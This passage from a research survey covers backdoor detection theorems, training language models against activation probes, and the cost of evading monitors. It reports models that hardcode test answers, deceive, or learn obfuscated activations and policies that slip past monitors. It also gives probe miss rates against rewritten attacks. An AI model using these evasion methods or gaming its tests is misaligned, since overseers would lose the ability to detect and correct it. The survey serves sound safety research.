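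For a class with a large VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence the defender can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor." The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and may be reduced to guessing if it isn't.

The defender wins by learning the function again from scratch. The defender draws a sample of the suspicious function's answers, learns a new function from it and uses the new function to predict the answer on the given input. A backdoor affects so few inputs that a small enough sample will probably miss them all, in which case the new function won't have the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspicious function's answer.

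For example, if d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the method uses samples of about 200,000 answers. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer, and with enough repetitions the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

The method fails when ε is too large, because an attacker can choose D so that all inputs come from a set of d points that functions in F can label in any way. The attacker then changes the answer on one of these points. The other answers don't reveal the change, because F also contains a legitimate function that gives exactly these answers, including the changed one.

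This general method takes exponential time, so it is impractical. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable, provided that ε is small enough. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that the algorithm almost always finds a function with few errors.

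The converse doesn't hold in general, so a defender doesn't always have to be able to learn the function. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of functions that is efficiently defendable even though no efficient algorithm can learn it. The class is artificial and depends on an idealized source of random functions that every program can consult.

Decision trees are a more natural example. Each input to a decision tree follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. At most one input in 2^20 reaches any given leaf that is 20 or more questions deep, so a random input reaches such a leaf at most 1,000/2^20 of the time, or about 0.1%.

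Suppose the attacker can change at most one answer in 2^40. Every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both the original tree and the backdoored tree also gets a changed answer. The two paths must together contain at least 40 questions, or too many answers would change. The trigger is random, so its path in the original tree almost always has fewer than 20 questions, and its path in the backdoored tree must then have more than 20. The defender only has to check how many questions the input went through, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

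Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it looks at how the function reached its answer on this one input. It is the closest method in their paper to an activation monitor. It also suggests a simple rule for other systems of raising an alarm when some internal part does something it rarely does on ordinary inputs.

The rule can fail even for simple formulas. One of their examples is a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on only one of its 2^n inputs, the trigger. On random inputs, each gate receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any gate. If the defender first rewrites the formula in an equivalent but simpler form, one part of it becomes active only on the trigger and one other input. Whether a monitor can find a rare event may therefore depend on how the computation is written.

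### Circuits that no efficient defender can monitor

The negative result concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of simple logic gates that an efficient program can run. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, this class is not efficiently defendable, and no polynomial-time defense can do noticeably better than a coin flip.

The defender in this theorem has all the information a monitor could use, including the full circuit, the value of every gate and the trigger itself. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game, because the backdoor changes only one answer in 2^n and the VC dimension of these circuits is far smaller than 2^n. So the information is present, but no efficient defender can extract it. If the theorem's assumptions hold, premise 3 of the optimist's argument is therefore false as a general claim about computation.

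The result also shows where the appeal to use fails. Every gate in the circuit is trivial to read, and so is the next step that uses its value, but no gate has to represent in a recognizable form that this input is the trigger. A monitor can therefore read every step and still be unable to identify which kind of computation the circuit is performing.

It is still unknown whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n, are efficiently defendable. The question is relevant to monitoring because a language model computing a single token is also shallow compared with its size, though the comparison is loose. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, so a defense would have to work without relearning them.

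### What gradient descent is likely to find

The main objection is that the theorems describe networks that an adversary designed, while real networks come from gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result for random features a proof of concept, since developers usually train a network's initial random weights. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits.

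The objection is strong for a developer monitoring its own model. Encryption alone wouldn't hide a plan, because the network has to decrypt the plan to use it. The key would be somewhere in the weights, and the developer could in principle run the same decryption. An adversary needs obfuscation to prevent this, but gradient descent improves a network through many small changes that each have to help a little, and a half-finished obfuscation scheme probably wouldn't help at all.

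The developer also knows more than the defender in the game. Christiano and colleagues point out that a developer has access to the whole training process, including the data, which may be enough to detect a trigger despite some obfuscation. In their construction, the defender could easily find the trigger if it had the secret key that the attacker used to build the circuit.

The problem remains despite this objection, because a network can be hard to read without any cryptography. Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in this informal sense. Researchers still struggle to work out how ordinary networks compute their answers, even when nothing in the training rewarded concealment. A function as simple as parity can also defeat a linear probe.

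Bogdanov and colleagues show that cryptographic hardness can occur in a network without anyone designing it. Engineers use layers of random weights for ordinary purposes such as compressing data. Under the theorem's conditions, these layers contain pairs of inputs that no efficient algorithm can find, even if nobody has planted a backdoor. But the layers hide coincidences between inputs, which are very different from a plan that the network carries out.

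The objection also weakens the encouraging theorems. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, which the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes as the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training so that it can misbehave later. In this comparison, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is a situation in which the deceptive model misbehaves. Those situations depend on the model's design and training data, so they aren't random, as triggers must be for the defense in the game to work. Learning the function again is also a doubtful defense, because a similar learning process produced the deception.

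Mechanistic defenses may carry over better. If a monitor could recognize the mechanism by which a deceptive model concludes that it is in training, it wouldn't matter much how the mechanism arose. The readings of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 are a rough attempt at something similar. Christiano and colleagues so far have few examples of mechanistic defenses with proofs, and the main one is for decision trees.

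The worst-case theorems matter most when the developer doesn't trust whoever trained the model, for example after downloading it from a stranger. The developer can ask the trainer for proof that it ran the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a dishonest trainer can plant the backdoors they describe for random-feature networks by tampering only with those numbers. Verification is also much harder if the developer relies on the trainer's expertise as well as its computers.

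### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the model's answers. If two inputs are less than a distance σ apart, their averages are almost the same, so a backdoor that relies on a much smaller change stops working. Their proof assumes nothing about the model, which may be malicious, but it does assume that the correct answers change smoothly with the input. Otherwise, the averaging would spoil good answers too.

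The method works only if the trigger changes the input by a limited amount. An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and raising σ makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that averaging relies on the model giving correct answers on most inputs near the one in question, but an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the answers on all its neighbors too.

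Their own method queries the model on random inputs rather than inputs in the neighborhood, and an attacker can't corrupt random inputs without lowering the model's overall accuracy. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (so that results wrap around at n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. With n = 100, x = 30, y = 45 and u = 62, the program should return 92, then 83, and then 75, which is the correct sum. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

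Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can remove backdoors from machine-learning models, even backdoors that are impossible to detect. The cleaned model is accurate and essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. The proofs assume that the correct answers have a simple structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial, or depending on only a few of the inputs. The defender doesn't need access to the model's weights or activations.

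These proofs support the earlier finding of Gluch and Goldwasser that mitigation can be possible where detection isn't. If the approach worked for language models, a developer could prevent some kinds of harm without reading the model's plan, and hiding the plan from a monitor would no longer help an attacker. But a request to write a program or investigate a fraud isn't close to a linear function, and nobody has shown how to split it into random requests whose answers combine into the right one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

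## What happens when monitors are retrained again and again

Much of the optimistic case depends on refitting. When training changes a model, or when someone evades its monitor, the developer can fit a new probe to the current activations. Most designers of image detectors could not do this. But each new probe is exposed to the same training pressure or attack that defeated the old one. After enough rounds, the activations might no longer contain anything a probe can detect.

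### The dispute over training against probes

People have argued about this mostly in cases where a developer adds a probe's score to the training objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He writes that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called the practice "the most forbidden technique," and people on both sides of the dispute now use that name.

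*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares repeated training against a monitor to natural selection. Suppose training gives a model 100 bad tendencies, and a monitor detects 90 of them. Training against the monitor removes those 90 and leaves 10. Further capability training then adds another 100, and the cycle repeats. After ten rounds, the model has 100 bad tendencies and the monitor detects none of them, so the model looks safe. The post proposes that companies evaluate a version of the model from before any training against the monitor, and trust later versions no more than that one.

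Nanda defends the research by arguing that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that nobody has shown it is worse to apply that pressure to activations than to behavior. Interpretability also includes several tools, so if linear probes stop working, non-linear probes or activation oracles may still work. He does worry about refitting probes during training. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one to the finished model. But refitting the probe every hundred steps or so puts pressure on whether the model can be read at all, and he expects this to make it unreadable eventually. He also concedes that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

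A middle view is that the outcome depends on how far a model can re-encode a feature without damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly the rest of training favors that feature. A linear probe would be a poor defense against a tendency to avoid shutdown, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so training would keep bringing the tendency back. A probe could work much better at steering a model away from a shortcut it doesn't need, early in training. Even *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* grants that the practice it defends deserves its bad reputation.

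The dispute also has commercial stakes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, writes in *Intentional design* that it aims in the long term to work out what a model would learn from each piece of training data and then change what it learns.

### An experiment with frozen and updated probes

Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested the two ways of using a probe side by side in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026. They started with two small models that comply with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and the other was a copy of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behavior. They fitted the first probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, and then repeated four steps up to 50 times:

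1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores the activations at every token of those answers.
3. Training adjusts the model to lower the scores.
4. The researchers refit the probe to the changed model, using the same 1,500 labeled answers as before.

In the frozen version they skipped step 4. In another version they discarded the probe each time and trained a new one from scratch.

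The training objective has two parts:

L = L_probe + β · L_KL

L_probe = the average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ)

zₖ is the score that probe k gives to a token, and a positive score means harmful. A token adds nothing to L_probe once every probe scores it at −1 or lower. With one probe and three tokens that score 0.5, −0.4 and −2, the terms are 1.5, 0.6 and 0, and L_probe is 0.7. L_KL measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight. Neither part of the objective specifies a good answer or directly rewards refusal.

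With frozen probes, L_probe fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every run. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together to the safe side of the probe's threshold. The two groups were still easy to separate, but the old probe could no longer do it.

Refitting the monitors changed the result. The table shows average harmfulness on 40 requests held out from training. Some runs used a single linear probe, and others used a set of 16 non-linear probes, any one of which could raise the alarm.

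| Model and probes | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Retrained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The ordinary Llama 3, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09. Refitting the probe mattered, but updating an old one worked about as well as training a new one. By the end, some of the updated linear probes pointed almost at right angles to their starting direction. The direction that first marked harmful answers became nearly useless, but the researchers could track it as it moved.

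They also trained Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, against probes for dishonesty. They measured the result with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answer under pressure to lie. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the second answer doesn't contradict the first. The original model answered that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had existed, but when a user demanded an article proving that it hadn't, the model made up a whistleblower and a declassified memo. After training, it responded that the fossil evidence for the dinosaur was overwhelming.

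Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear set and 0.75 with a set of linear probes, while the model's general abilities hardly changed. These scores are probably slightly too high, because for each run the researchers reported the stage of training that scored highest on the same 100 questions. Each score also has a standard error of about 0.05 at that sample size. But luck and selection probably don't explain all of the rise to 0.75.

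### Whether fresh probes still worked

Fresh linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on the models trained with updated probes, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. So 50 rounds of refitting did not produce the unreadable model that Nanda expects eventually, although 50 rounds is short by commercial training standards. However, some of the later layers became harder to read when the researchers trained a new harmfulness probe from scratch every round.

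These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the tests used harmful and harmless answers from existing datasets. They show that the trained model still represents harm in text that someone else wrote. They provide little evidence about whether a probe would detect a harmful purpose behind the model's own innocent-looking answer, which a developer also needs to know. On the MASK questions, where the model's honesty had improved, a probe trained on other data had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

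Readers can also usually judge harmfulness from the text. The labels came from people who had done so, and a developer could train on such labels without using activations. The researchers tried this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. On Mistral, the probes did better with few examples, but DPO had nearly caught up at 5,000 pairs. Monitors would be most valuable for properties that nobody can see in the text, but the developer might have no labels of those properties for refitting the probe.

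This affects the natural-selection argument because refitting on the same labeled answers tracks known kinds of harm as their representations move, but does nothing about the 10 tendencies the first monitor missed, which are not labeled. The experiment is therefore good evidence that probes can keep up with a moving representation, but almost no evidence about blind spots.

Some of the improvement in harmfulness also came from worse text. At the stages the researchers selected, at most 1% of answers were open refusals. When a user asked how to make a bomb, one model's answer described a "bomb" as an especially flavorful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but had no usable content, and many, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or incoherent. The honesty experiment didn't have this problem.

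The improvement was also fragile. When the researchers further trained the Llama model with the updated set of probes on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama 3 stayed at 0.12 after the same training. They suspect that the further training overwrote a small change to the weights, but they haven't tested this. They also note that the jailbreaks they tried were not adapted to their method, so the low scores under attack don't show that the model is secure.

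### Using probes only to judge answers

In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, training could adjust the activations directly to suit the probe. A less direct method uses the probe only to score finished answers. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe was still largely reliable under this method.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared both methods on a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. For the gentler one, they had the model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one. In a comparison run, an ordinary text classifier picked the replies. Training on the classifier's picks reduced the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%, and training on the probes' picks reduced it to 14 or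 15%.

Surprisingly, fresh probes worked least well after training that had not involved a probe. Their AUROC was 0.770 after training with the text classifier, compared with 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. But DPO receives only pairs of texts in both cases, never the activations. The probe may still have favored pairs that differed in those features, but the result could also be due to chance, since Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and call their results noisy. They also can't tell whether the model stopped producing toxic thoughts or only stopped writing them down.

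When they instead trained the model on toxic comments while directly penalizing a frozen probe's score, toxic replies fell only from 38% to 35%, which could be noise in a test of 100 prompts. Newly trained probes were still accurate, with an AUROC of at least 0.957. This fits the later results from Zurich and Tübingen, where training against frozen probes changed behavior little and left the concept readable.

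Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The result depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and how strictly training keeps the model close to its starting point. In the one example they examined, their detector responded mainly to whether the answer was true, even for answers quite unlike its training data. But it also relied partly on incidental features, and they could write an answer by hand that misled it. A model trained against such a detector can lower its score either by answering truthfully or by exploiting the incidental features.

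The probe's design may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner's finding that models could learn to evade standard linear probes through reinforcement learning, but that evasion was resisted by probes that weight tokens by importance or keep only the highest token score.

### When training produces honesty

In most earlier experiments on evasion, researchers rewarded the model directly for harmful output. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, uses a more realistic setting. A model learns to write programs through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, and it gets a reward when its program passes some tests. It can earn that reward by solving the problem or by cheating, though nobody asks it to cheat. It cheats by hardcoding, which means writing the expected answers to the tests directly into the program.

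Taufeeque and colleagues trained a model with a penalty from a deception probe. The model could stay honest or become deceptive, and the deception could escape the probe in two ways. They call the first obfuscated activations, where the text is deceptive but the activations no longer trigger the probe. The second is an obfuscated policy, where the model writes a kind of deceptive text that the probe doesn't flag. They found that the penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Obfuscated activations appeared with or without the penalty, because the model's representations drifted during training.

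A short calculation shows why the penalty should have this limited effect. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and R(y) is the reward for that answer after subtracting the probe's penalty, then

expected reward = Σ p(y) · R(y)

A small change in the weights can raise this sum in two ways:

change = Σ R(y) · (change in p(y)) + Σ p(y) · (change in R(y))

The usual algorithms, policy-gradient methods, use only the first sum. They treat the reward as a fixed number computed after the answer. A shift in activations that lowers the probe's score but doesn't change the answer appears only in the second sum, so these methods don't train the model to produce it. The method in the Zurich and Tübingen study does account for how activations change the probe's score, which is why its frozen probes failed so quickly.

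Honesty emerged when both the probe's penalty and the penalty for moving away from the original model were high enough. To see why it might take both, suppose that

total = task reward − a · (probe score) − b · (distance from the original model)

and that the model can end up in one of three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Task reward | Probe score | Distance | Total with a = 0, b = 0.1 | Total with a = 0.5, b = 0 | Total with a = 0.5, b = 0.1 |
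| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest programs | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | **0.55** |
| Open cheating | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 | **0.90** | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Concealed cheating | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | **0.95** | 0.45 |

Open cheating scores highest without the probe's penalty, and concealed cheating scores highest when that is the only penalty. Honesty scores highest when both penalties apply, but only because the example assumes that concealed cheating moves the model much further from its starting point than honesty does. If concealment needed only a small change, the same penalties would produce concealed cheating. A developer would have to measure the size of that change for each task, and it could well differ between models.

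### Drift without an adversary

The abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* doesn't give the size of the drift. bigsnarfdude (2026) reports in *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post about the paper, that with no penalty from a probe, the AUROC of deception probes trained on subjects other than code fell from 0.991 to 0.376, while a probe trained on deception in code kept a perfect 1.000. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but the paper confirms that such drift happened without a penalty.

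No adversary is involved, because the probe is absent from training and nothing rewards a low score. Training changes the model's weights to improve the task reward, and the activations change as a side effect, but the probe keeps applying its old weights to them. This may also partly explain why fresh probes did badly after Wehner and Fritz trained with a text classifier.

Some drift is easy to repair. Suppose honest answers average a score of −1 and deceptive ones +1, with the threshold at 0. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −4 and −2, and the monitor never raises an alarm. But the scores keep the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged and a new threshold of −3 fixes the problem. The frozen probes in the Zurich and Tübingen study failed in roughly this way.

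At an AUROC of 0.376, the probe now tends to score cheating lower than honest work, so no threshold will make it useful. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.624, which is still poor, and the developer would need labeled examples of the new behavior to know that the reversal would help.

bigsnarfdude explains the fall as a change in what the model treats as wrong. When asked, the trained models were more likely to call hardcoding acceptable, with a rate of 45 to 65% compared with 10 to 40% before. If this explanation is right, the probe may have been reading the model correctly, in the sense that the model no longer represented hardcoding as deceptive. The developer would still want to catch the cheating. The argument that a harmful plan must be represented somewhere doesn't help much here, because the model may represent the plan perfectly well as ordinary programming.

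Refitting is only a partial remedy. According to the blog post, retraining after every training step didn't restore the general deception probes. A developer can fit a probe to deception in code, as the perfect score shows, but needs labeled examples and has to know to look for that kind of deception. Another check is to run the new model's answers through the original model and apply the original probe to the original model's activations. The probe still fits because the original model hasn't changed, but this works only if the original model can recognize the deception from the text.

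### Probes trained on too little variety

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same and only the conversations change. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under instructions to answer either honestly or falsely, and the probes separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang or formal academic prose. The average AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.76 on the three smaller models and to 0.485 on the largest, which is slightly worse than guessing. Kumar attributes the difference to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which removes more of the incidental cues the probe had learned.

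Broader training data seemed to solve this. Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the failures were entirely due to narrow training data.

That conclusion is stronger than the results support. For the new test on the largest model, Kumar read layer 34 instead of layer 27, which the original test used. At layer 34, a probe trained without any added styles reached 0.921 on the unseen styles. So most of the recovery from 0.485 came from changing the layer, and the broader data added about 0.06. That is still a worthwhile gain for little extra work, but a developer who refits a probe without reconsidering which layer it reads might gain much less.

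It is also unclear what these probes detect. In 29 to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, and the probes flagged these examples as reliably as the real lies. The probes may therefore be detecting the instruction to lie, in which case they would be useless against a model that decides to deceive without being told to. Kumar acknowledges this, and suggests that a probe could respond the same way to an intention to deceive.

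The probes also didn't work well on other kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.46 on deceptive role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own belief. Reading a better layer didn't close the gap. Someone who keeps retraining a monitor therefore can't assume that one kind of deception will cover the rest, and has to keep adding new kinds to the training data. Kumar tested only one model family, so others may behave differently.

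### Why repeated retraining can both fail and succeed

Two results on repeated retraining seem to contradict each other, but they concern different questions. Bailey and colleagues reportedly still found evasions after more than 70 rounds of retraining a monitor. In the study from Zurich and Tübingen, up to 50 rounds of refitting made models safer and left them readable. The number of rounds is similar, so it can't explain the difference.

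An attacker looks for a low monitor score among the cases where the harmful behavior still happens. In simplified form, the attacker's problem is to

minimize the monitor's score over all inputs for which the model does the harmful thing

Every solution to this problem is an evasion, because the attacker throws away the inputs that make the model behave well. Training against a probe has no such condition:

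minimize the probe's score, plus β times the distance from the original model, over all weights

A model can also lower the probe's score by changing its answers, for example by responding to the bomb request with a cooking recipe. While the probe is frozen, training finds an easier solution, which is to move the activations past the probe's threshold. Refitting the probe removes that solution each time, until changing the answers becomes the easiest way to lower the score. This is Nanda's point that a probe only has to be harder to fool than the behavior is to improve.

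Another difference is that the developer has the last move in training, but an attacker who can respond to each new monitor always moves after the developer.

How much each side can change matters less than one might expect. Fresh probes kept working after training, even though training adjusts far more values than any user can, while an attacker who could change much less kept finding evasions. A harmless way to satisfy the objective seems to help the developer more than a limit on the number of adjustable values.

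This explanation also predicts that refitting during training should stop working when deception earns more reward than honesty, as it would if a developer rewarded a sales agent for revenue and misleading customers brought in more of it. Training would then favor keeping the deception while evading the monitor, much as an attacker tries to do. The coding tasks in *The Obfuscation Atlas* are a mild case because honest programs also earn a reward, yet honesty still required strong penalties. If honest work earned almost nothing, the penalties would have to be much stronger, and the model might learn to do very little. Nobody seems to have tested refitted probes in that situation.

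Even where refitting the monitor works in training, users can still attack the finished model. Training succeeded because the model produced a harmless answer, but a user searching for a harmful answer doesn't want that one. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers accept that attacks designed for this type of defense can get around it, and they suggest combining their method with safety training on the model's text.

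## Whether raising the cost of evasion is enough

If users can keep finding ways past a monitor, the developer can still make evasion take more effort than it is worth. Much of ordinary security works this way. Safe makers, for example, rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a skilled burglar, and cryptographers measure a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models, arguing that defenders should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness.

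Safety tests usually report the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries, which hides how much effort they took. If every attack succeeds on the first try against one model and on the tenth against another, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second model took ten times as many tries.

### What an attacker pays

Evasion can cost an attacker computing time, queries, skilled work and the risk of being noticed. It can also cost ability, because the model may do the harmful task worse when the attacker has to hide it from the monitor. A simple formula combines these costs:

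expected profit = s · r · V − C − q · P

V is what the harmful work would be worth without a monitor, and r is the share of that value that remains after evasion. s is the probability that the attack succeeds, and C is the cost of computing, queries and labor. q is the probability of being caught, and P is the loss if that happens.

Suppose V is $10,000, s is 0.5, r is 0.6, C is $1,000, q is 0.2 and P is $5,000. The attacker expects to gain $3,000 and lose $2,000, for a profit of $1,000. The developer can eliminate this profit without making evasion impossible by doubling C, doubling q, or reducing r to 0.4.

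Computation is the easiest cost to measure, and attacks on small models without a monitor need very little of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the operations needed before half of all attacks succeeded on three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Between the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (7 billion), the count rose from 20 to 400 trillion for the most demanding kind of attack, but only from 8 to 23 trillion for the least demanding. A modern graphics processor can do 23 trillion operations in about a second. On the largest model, the least demanding attack also succeeded more often than the most demanding one, so an attacker would have no reason to use the latter. A defense therefore raises the cost of evasion only as much as it raises the computation needed for the least demanding attack that works.

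The average effort over many requests can also be misleading, because some kinds of harmful output take about five times as much effort to obtain as others from the same model.

Attackers put most of their effort into finding a method that works. Once someone has found one, they can use it repeatedly or post it online, and the next person has to do almost no work. But if the method makes the model less capable, everyone who uses it gets worse results each time.

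### Lost ability

The model's loss of ability is the most interesting of these drawbacks of evasion because it reduces the harm the model can do. If evading the monitor leaves the model too confused to carry out a cyberattack, the developer can tolerate the evasion.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two attacks that disguise requests and answers, similar to attacks that had defeated Anthropic's older text classifiers. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, with and without the disguises. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first disguise and to 49% with the second. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop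 methods that weaken the model even less.

Those losses came from disguising text. An attacker facing an activation monitor has to disguise the model's processing, which could cause larger losses. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that evading monitors reduced a model's performance on a complex coding task. They call this loss an obfuscation tax.

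A loss on one complex task doesn't show that the loss grows with difficulty. It would grow only if harder tasks depended more on the activations the monitor reads. This is plausible for a monitor that reads the representations a model reasons with, since removing these from Claude ruined its two-step reasoning but barely affected its answers to simple knowledge questions. It is much less plausible for a probe that relies on incidental features.

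The loss would also have to build up over a task. Suppose a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time normally and 97% of the time while evading the monitor. It finishes a 10-step task with no errors 90% of the time normally and 74% while evading. On a 100-step task, the figures are 37% and 5%. So a small loss per step can make a long task likely to fail, unless the model can notice and correct its mistakes.

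This calculation assumes that the attacker has to evade the monitor at every step. If only 3 of the 100 steps look harmful, the attacker can do the other 97 openly, and the success rate drops only from 37% to 34%. The attacker could also do those three steps by hand or with an unmonitored model.

Finally, the harmful task would have to require nearly all of the model's ability. A stronger model might lose 25 points on a test and still be able to do the harm. A loss that protects people from today's model may therefore not protect them from its successor, even if the monitor works equally well on both.

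### The probes in Gemini and Claude

In January 2026, Google and Anthropic each described a monitoring system that runs a low-compute probe on all traffic and a language model on the suspicious part. Both systems are meant to stop users from misusing a model. Neither company tested its system on a model trained to avoid detection.

Google's probe reads one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processes a prompt, and looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. In the two-stage version, prompts with low scores pass, those with high scores trigger the alarm, and a second Gemini model judges the ones in between. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Combining the two had a lower error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide.

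The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used alone as a monitor.

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
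| Requests rewritten to hide their purpose, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

In Google's own test, a language model wrote the last group of prompts automatically. With a miss rate of 42.5%, an attacker who sent such prompts would need only two or three tries on average to get one past the probe, if the tries were independent and nobody closed the account. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't fully solve jailbreaks or multi-turn conversations.

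Automation may make better monitors easier to build. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It closed about half the gap between a standard probe and the best achievable performance. They also used it to improve their test attacks, so automation can reduce the effort required of both attackers and defenders.

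Anthropic's system monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on all the model's layers scores each exchange while the model is writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic with blocking turned off. It would have refused 0.05% of requests.

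To test the new system, Anthropic offered bounties to outside participants for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions in a set about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the new system with three earlier ones and shows how much computing each uses relative to the oldest.

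| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 |
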